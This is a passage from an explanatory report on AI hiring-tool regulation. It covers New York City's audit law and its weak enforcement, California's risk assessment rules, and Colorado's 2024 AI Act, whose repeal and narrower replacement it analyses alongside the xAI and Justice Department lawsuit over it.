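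In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The tools looked worse in this collection, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The paper also shows weaknesses in the audits themselves. The city lets an employer rely on data pooled from a vendor's other customers, so the employer's published audit may include few or none of its own applicants. Some audits used scores that the auditor had generated at random.

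Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the true ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unidentified applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, compared with 28% if they resembled the identified applicants. Colorado's employers would have faced the same problem, and the statute included no guidance on how to handle it.

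New York City rarely checked whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right agency.

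The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells these audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.) The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why so few people complained. It has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

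These findings are strong evidence that a duty fails when companies decide whether it applies to them and officials wait for complaints. They are much weaker evidence about whether assessments reduce discrimination, because neither study compared hiring before and after the law. Colorado's attorney general could have started with the statements on deployers' websites instead of waiting for complaints, but would still have needed staff who could recognise a bad assessment.

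### Evidence from a classroom

Writing an assessment might change the writers' minds even if nobody else reads it. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) tested this with 38 students in one 80-minute class. In teams of three or four, the students played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and representatives of the users. Each team filled in one of three real templates, from Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US government's council of chief information officers. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot that interviewed job applicants, and the rest assessed a general-purpose version.

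Afterwards, half the students chose a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent for their product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. More students also proposed ways to reduce a harm instead of just naming it.

The templates strongly influenced what the students noticed. Five students who used Microsoft's template, which asked about stereotyping, listed it as a top concern afterwards, and no students who used the other two templates did. By the same logic, Colorado's list would have drawn employers' attention towards discrimination and away from plain inaccuracy.

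The study is small and shows at most that a template can affect how people think. Johnson and Heidari did not test for statistical significance, and no group discussed the product without a template, so the discussion itself may have caused some of the change. The students also had no product to sell. One student noticed that the Canadian form had a question about whether a procedure existed for dealing with a problem, but none about what the procedure had to include, a weakness that would matter in a real company.

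### California and other states

Unlike Colorado's 2024 assessment rules, California's took effect. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote them under the state's consumer privacy statute, and they have applied since 1 January 2026. A business must complete a risk assessment before it starts certain uses of personal data, including selling it and using automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for significant decisions about people. For uses that were already under way, businesses have until 31 December 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

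A California assessment must describe the purpose of the processing, the data, the benefits, the harm to people's privacy and the safeguards. A business may consider discrimination among the harms, but the assessment is mainly about privacy. Its stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits. That goal is more ambitious than anything in Colorado's list, but the business itself weighs the risks against the benefits.

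Mondaq's *CPPA Adopts ADMT, Cybersecurity and Risk Assessment Regulations* explains that the first filings, covering assessments from 2026 and 2027, are due by 1 April 2028. Businesses file only basic information, such as the number of assessments they conducted and the kinds of data covered, and an executive must attest to it. The agency or the state attorney general can demand the full reports. The filings will therefore show California's regulator which businesses claim to have done an assessment, information that Colorado's attorney general would have had to request. They will contain much less than the summary reports the FTC would receive under the federal bills.

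Other states considered Colorado's model, but most did not enact it. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094 in 2025, with impact assessments and a presumption of reasonable care, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March. Connecticut's Senate passed a similar bill in 2024, but the House never voted on it. In 2025, Connecticut adopted a narrower duty by amending its privacy law to require impact assessments for profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

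Illinois's employment rules, which took effect in January 2026, require notice and ban discriminatory use of AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The first version of Texas's AI bill, HB 1709, would have required deployers to complete impact assessments. The version enacted in 2025, HB 149, dropped that duty for private companies and prohibits using AI with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully. Disparate impact alone does not prove that intent, so a Texas employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.67 would not violate the act on that basis alone, and the act would not require the employer to calculate the ratio.

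## The case against assessment duties, and Colorado's repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 law and, the same day, asked legislators to change it. In his signing letter, he wrote that the law "creates a complex compliance regime" for businesses that develop or deploy AI in the state, with "narrow exceptions for small deployers," according to Pluribus News. He worried that the law would hold back a growing industry and that a patchwork of state laws would deter competition.

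The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked the governor for a veto ten days earlier. It complained that nobody had first studied which harms existing law failed to cover, and predicted that compliance costs would keep small firms from using tools that help them compete with large ones. AFSA (2024), a trade association for consumer lenders, and other business groups objected that the bill had passed the legislature in less than four weeks. Key decisions had depended on a similar bill in Connecticut, which then failed.

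The complaint about small firms has some merit, because much of the work in an assessment is the same however many people a company screens. A firm with 60 staff and 300 applicants a year would have had to cover the same seven items as one with 6,000 staff and 30,000 applicants. The law's concessions for small employers and for groups of similar systems would not have helped a 60-person firm with a single tool. But the Chamber's letter contains no estimate of what the work would have cost, and its evidence that small firms were avoiding AI over legal worries came from a survey published before the bill was introduced.

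Some businesses supported the law. Workday, which sells hiring software, called it "a critical first step" that other states should follow, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Workday could have spread its compliance costs over many customers, so its support is weak evidence of how heavy the burden would be for a small employer.

Others thought the law was too weak. The attorney general's office testified that the bill had too few guardrails, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Consumer advocates such as EPIC considered the testing requirements an important part of the law's protection. In their view, dropping the tests saves employers money while the people a faulty tool wrongly rejects are still harmed.

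### Two years of attempted changes

Less than a month after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Rodriguez promised to revise the law before it took effect. They wanted to rely less on advance disclosure and more on investigations by the attorney general after the fact. That would have undercut the main purpose of an assessment, which is to find discrimination early.

Agreeing on the details was much harder. Rodriguez introduced a bill to narrow the law in the last days of the 2025 session, then dropped it when the two sides could not reach a deal. Legislators tried again that August, in a special session that Polis had called mainly to deal with the state budget. They could not agree on how to divide liability between developers and deployers, so SB 25B-004 changed only the start date, to 30 June 2026.

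Employers thought a vendor should be liable if its screening tool discriminated when used exactly as instructed, but vendors did not want to answer for their customers' decisions. In March 2026 Polis released a draft that would have held the developer liable in that case and the deployer liable if it had modified or misused the tool, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). That spring, the National Law Review warned that nobody had yet introduced a bill, although the session ended on 13 May.

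### The constitutional challenge

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models founded by Elon Musk, sued Weiser in federal court. Its six claims relied on the constitutional provisions on speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The lawsuit gave legislators another reason to finish the repeal, but it probably did not cause it, since Polis had released his draft in March.

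xAI argued that the law would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. That is easier to imagine of a chatbot than of software that screens warehouse applications. Still, courts have taken speech objections to assessments seriously. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought the state was compelling companies to give opinions and pressing them to censor. Colorado could have replied that its assessments were about decisions on jobs and loans, not about what anyone may read.

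The commerce claim looks weaker, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork-sales law that affected farms in other states. A company could fairly complain that the statute was vague because it did not specify how large a gap between groups was acceptable, but courts have applied the "reasonable care" standard to accidents for more than a century.

The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and focused on equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity (Justice Department, 2026). The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not private companies, so the department had to show that Colorado was pushing companies to treat people differently by race or sex.

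The department bases its argument on the duties to monitor results, assess the risk of discrimination and correct problems. Because results almost always differ somewhat between groups, it says, a deployer afraid of being sued would adjust its system until the differences disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance," in the words of its complaint.

The warehouse employer's tool passed 30% of white applicants and 20% of Hispanic applicants. The employer could lower the pass mark only for Hispanic applicants, the kind of adjustment the department feared. But since 1991 federal law has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores by race, and Colorado's law also covered unlawful differential treatment. It would be safer to remove the rule about employment gaps for everybody, as the employer did in the earlier example.

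Even that response raises a legal question, because the employer would be changing a neutral rule after looking at results by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did much better than Black ones. The city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate impact case. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to all groups. That suggests the warehouse employer would face less legal risk if it redesigned its tool for next year's applicants than if it threw out this year's results.

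The wording of Colorado's statute weakens the department's case. The ban covered only unlawful differences, so an employer could have kept a lawful rule even if it disadvantaged Hispanic applicants. But the department reasonably argued that companies would have to act "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". An employer unsure whether its rule was lawful might drop it to be safe.

The statute also excluded the use of a system solely for self-testing to identify or prevent discrimination, so the employer could have run its tool on old applications to look for a gap without committing a new violation. This only partly answers the department's objection, which was mainly to what companies would do after finding a gap.

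Colorado would have had the most trouble defending the exclusion for diversity. It covered using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Expanding a pool is narrower than choosing people from it by race, and federal law would still have applied. But the state might have excused a system that sent extra job advertisements to one racial group while penalising a system that favoured a different group. Legislators could have deleted this exclusion and kept the duty to assess.

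If courts accepted the department's broader argument, it would also threaten Title VII's disparate impact rules, which likewise give employers a reason to check their results by race. No court had ruled on any of this when Polis signed the repeal on 14 May.

### What the 2026 law requires

The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duties to look for discrimination and keeps most of the duties owed to individuals, with changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the assessment and risk management requirements as burdensome. Many of the firm's business clients presumably share this view.

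| Deployer's duty | 2024 law, which never took effect | 2026 law, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons for the decision | Description of the decision and the technology's role, within 30 days |
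| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

The warehouse employer must clearly notify applicants that it uses the tool, for example through a link on its application page. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe to them the decision and the tool's part in it, and explain how to get more information, correct wrong data and ask for human review. It must provide that review where commercially reasonable. It must also keep records of its compliance for at least three years after each decision.

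Under the statute's definition of human review, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply defer to the software. The employer's tool rejected 580 of its 800 white and Hispanic applicants. If they all asked for a review and each took 20 minutes, one person would need almost five weeks to finish. An employer might argue that this is not "commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define.

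The law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. It exempts most health-care organisations, except when they make employment decisions, and generally treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms. It has no general exemption for small employers, so a 30-person firm that could have avoided an assessment under the 2024 law will owe rejected applicants the same explanations as a large one.

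Before suing, the attorney general must give a business 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. This requirement does not apply to knowing or repeated violations, and expires in 2030. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about two days a week. The duties apply for only half of that year, but the funding is still very little for a law covering every sizeable employer, lender and landlord in the state that uses such tools.

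Legislators also settled the dispute about liability. If someone proves unlawful discrimination under existing state law, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended. Contract terms that make one of them pay for the other's discrimination are generally void. The developer therefore has a financial reason to test its tool, even though the new law doesn't require it to.

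Colorado still requires some assessments under a separate statute, the Colorado Privacy Act. Businesses covered by that act must assess profiling that creates a foreseeable risk of unlawful disparate impact. But the act does not protect job applicants, so the warehouse employer has no such duty towards them.

### Individual rights and group patterns

Polis called the replacement "a model for the rest of the country", according to 710 KNUS's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*. The best argument for it is that a notice reaches the person affected, while an assessment stays in a company's files. If a screening tool confuses an applicant with someone else who has the same name, she has a strong incentive to find the error and can ask for a correction. An annual assessment might never reveal it. People also learn from the notice that an algorithm played a part in the decision, which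 they often wouldn't otherwise know.

An applicant sees only her own result. If the tool had passed Hispanic applicants at the same 30% rate as white applicants, 60 of the 200 would have passed instead of 40. Nobody can tell from the 160 rejection letters which 20 applicants would have passed. The right to correct data would not help if the tool marked people down for employment gaps that really happened, and the statute excludes scores and predictions from correction.

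A human reviewer might help some of the 20, but only those who ask for a review. The reviewer would also see only one file at a time, and might consider a long employment gap a good reason for rejection. An employer that knew its applicants' ethnicity could compare the pass rates in a few minutes, but the new law doesn't require it to.

Individual rights and assessments therefore catch different problems, and the 2024 law required both. The case for dropping the assessment has to be that it cost too much for what it would have found. Neither side has shown how much it would have found.

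### The draft rules

The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. Weiser's department published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) set out the US Chamber's objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

One concerns how to tell whether a tool influenced a decision. Under the draft, if a recruiter saw that the tool had failed an applicant and then rejected her, the department would presume the tool had materially influenced the decision. The employer could rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw argued that the presumption treats correlation as causation, because a careful recruiter will often agree with an accurate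 tool.

That is true, but without a presumption the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. Employers could then escape the law by saying that a person made every decision, a loophole much like the one in New York City's hiring law.

The Chamber also opposed a rule requiring deployers to name the sources of their data, including particular data brokers, schools and former employers. It wanted deployers to list categories instead, such as "public records". A name is much more useful to an applicant trying to correct an error, because she then knows whom to contact. But a small employer could find it difficult to trace every source, particularly if a vendor bought the data from someone else.

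Another draft rule would let people obtain their final score or ranking. The Chamber warned that competitors or fraudsters could use the scores to work out how a model operates. The rule could also partly replace the repealed assessment, because a union or civil rights group could collect scores from several hundred applicants and compare them by race or age, although volunteers might differ from other applicants.

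Business groups also wanted more time. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or staged deadlines. The department offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw complained that the department had not calculated what compliance would cost. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banks and technology companies raised possible conflicts with existing laws.

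EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, proposed that companies give reasons specific to each decision and record what human reviewers actually considered (Contestability's *Making review rights usable*). The first proposal would fill a gap in the statute, which requires a description of the decision and the tool's role but does not expressly require the reasons for a rejection. Applicants who learn only that software ranked them low have little basis for challenging the decision.

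On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the date the law would apply. Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, won the November election to succeed Weiser as attorney general (Law360, *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*) and will have to enforce the law.

### The pause in enforcement

Griswold may be unable to enforce the law for some time. On 27 April 2026, at the request of xAI, Weiser and the Justice Department, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado suspended enforcement of the 2024 law and of any replacement passed in that session. Under the court's *Minute Order* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the final adoption of rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June by counting from the signing of SB 26-189 instead of the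 adoption of rules.

If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January. The attorney general may not pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request or in the 14 days afterwards. The order does not limit this bar to violations by xAI. If the court ruled on 1 June, the attorney general could never act against an employer that sent no explanations in March. Applicants could still sue under discrimination law.

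The docket showed no request for an injunction as of 16 November. xAI may need to rewrite its complaint before seeking one, because the new law contains neither the duty of care nor the diversity exclusion that the complaint challenged. xAI could still argue that requiring notices and explanations compels speech, but courts usually uphold rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their services.

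### Federal pressure on state laws

The Justice Department's intervention was part of a wider campaign. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains. The order criticised Colorado's law by name, saying it might force AI models to produce false results. The department repeated this claim when it joined xAI's case.

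For a hiring tool, the charge holds only if the original results were true. The warehouse employer cannot say that a lower pass rate for Hispanic applicants reflects their real prospects until it has tested the rules that produced the gap, and an assessment would have been one way to test them.

Criticism continued after the repeal. A Trump administration proposal issued in July 2026 and aimed at state AI laws again mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

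An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs a court to strike the law down, or a federal statute or valid agency rule that overrides it. Congress had shown little interest in passing such a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Jenner & Block noted in spring 2026 that later attempts had also failed.
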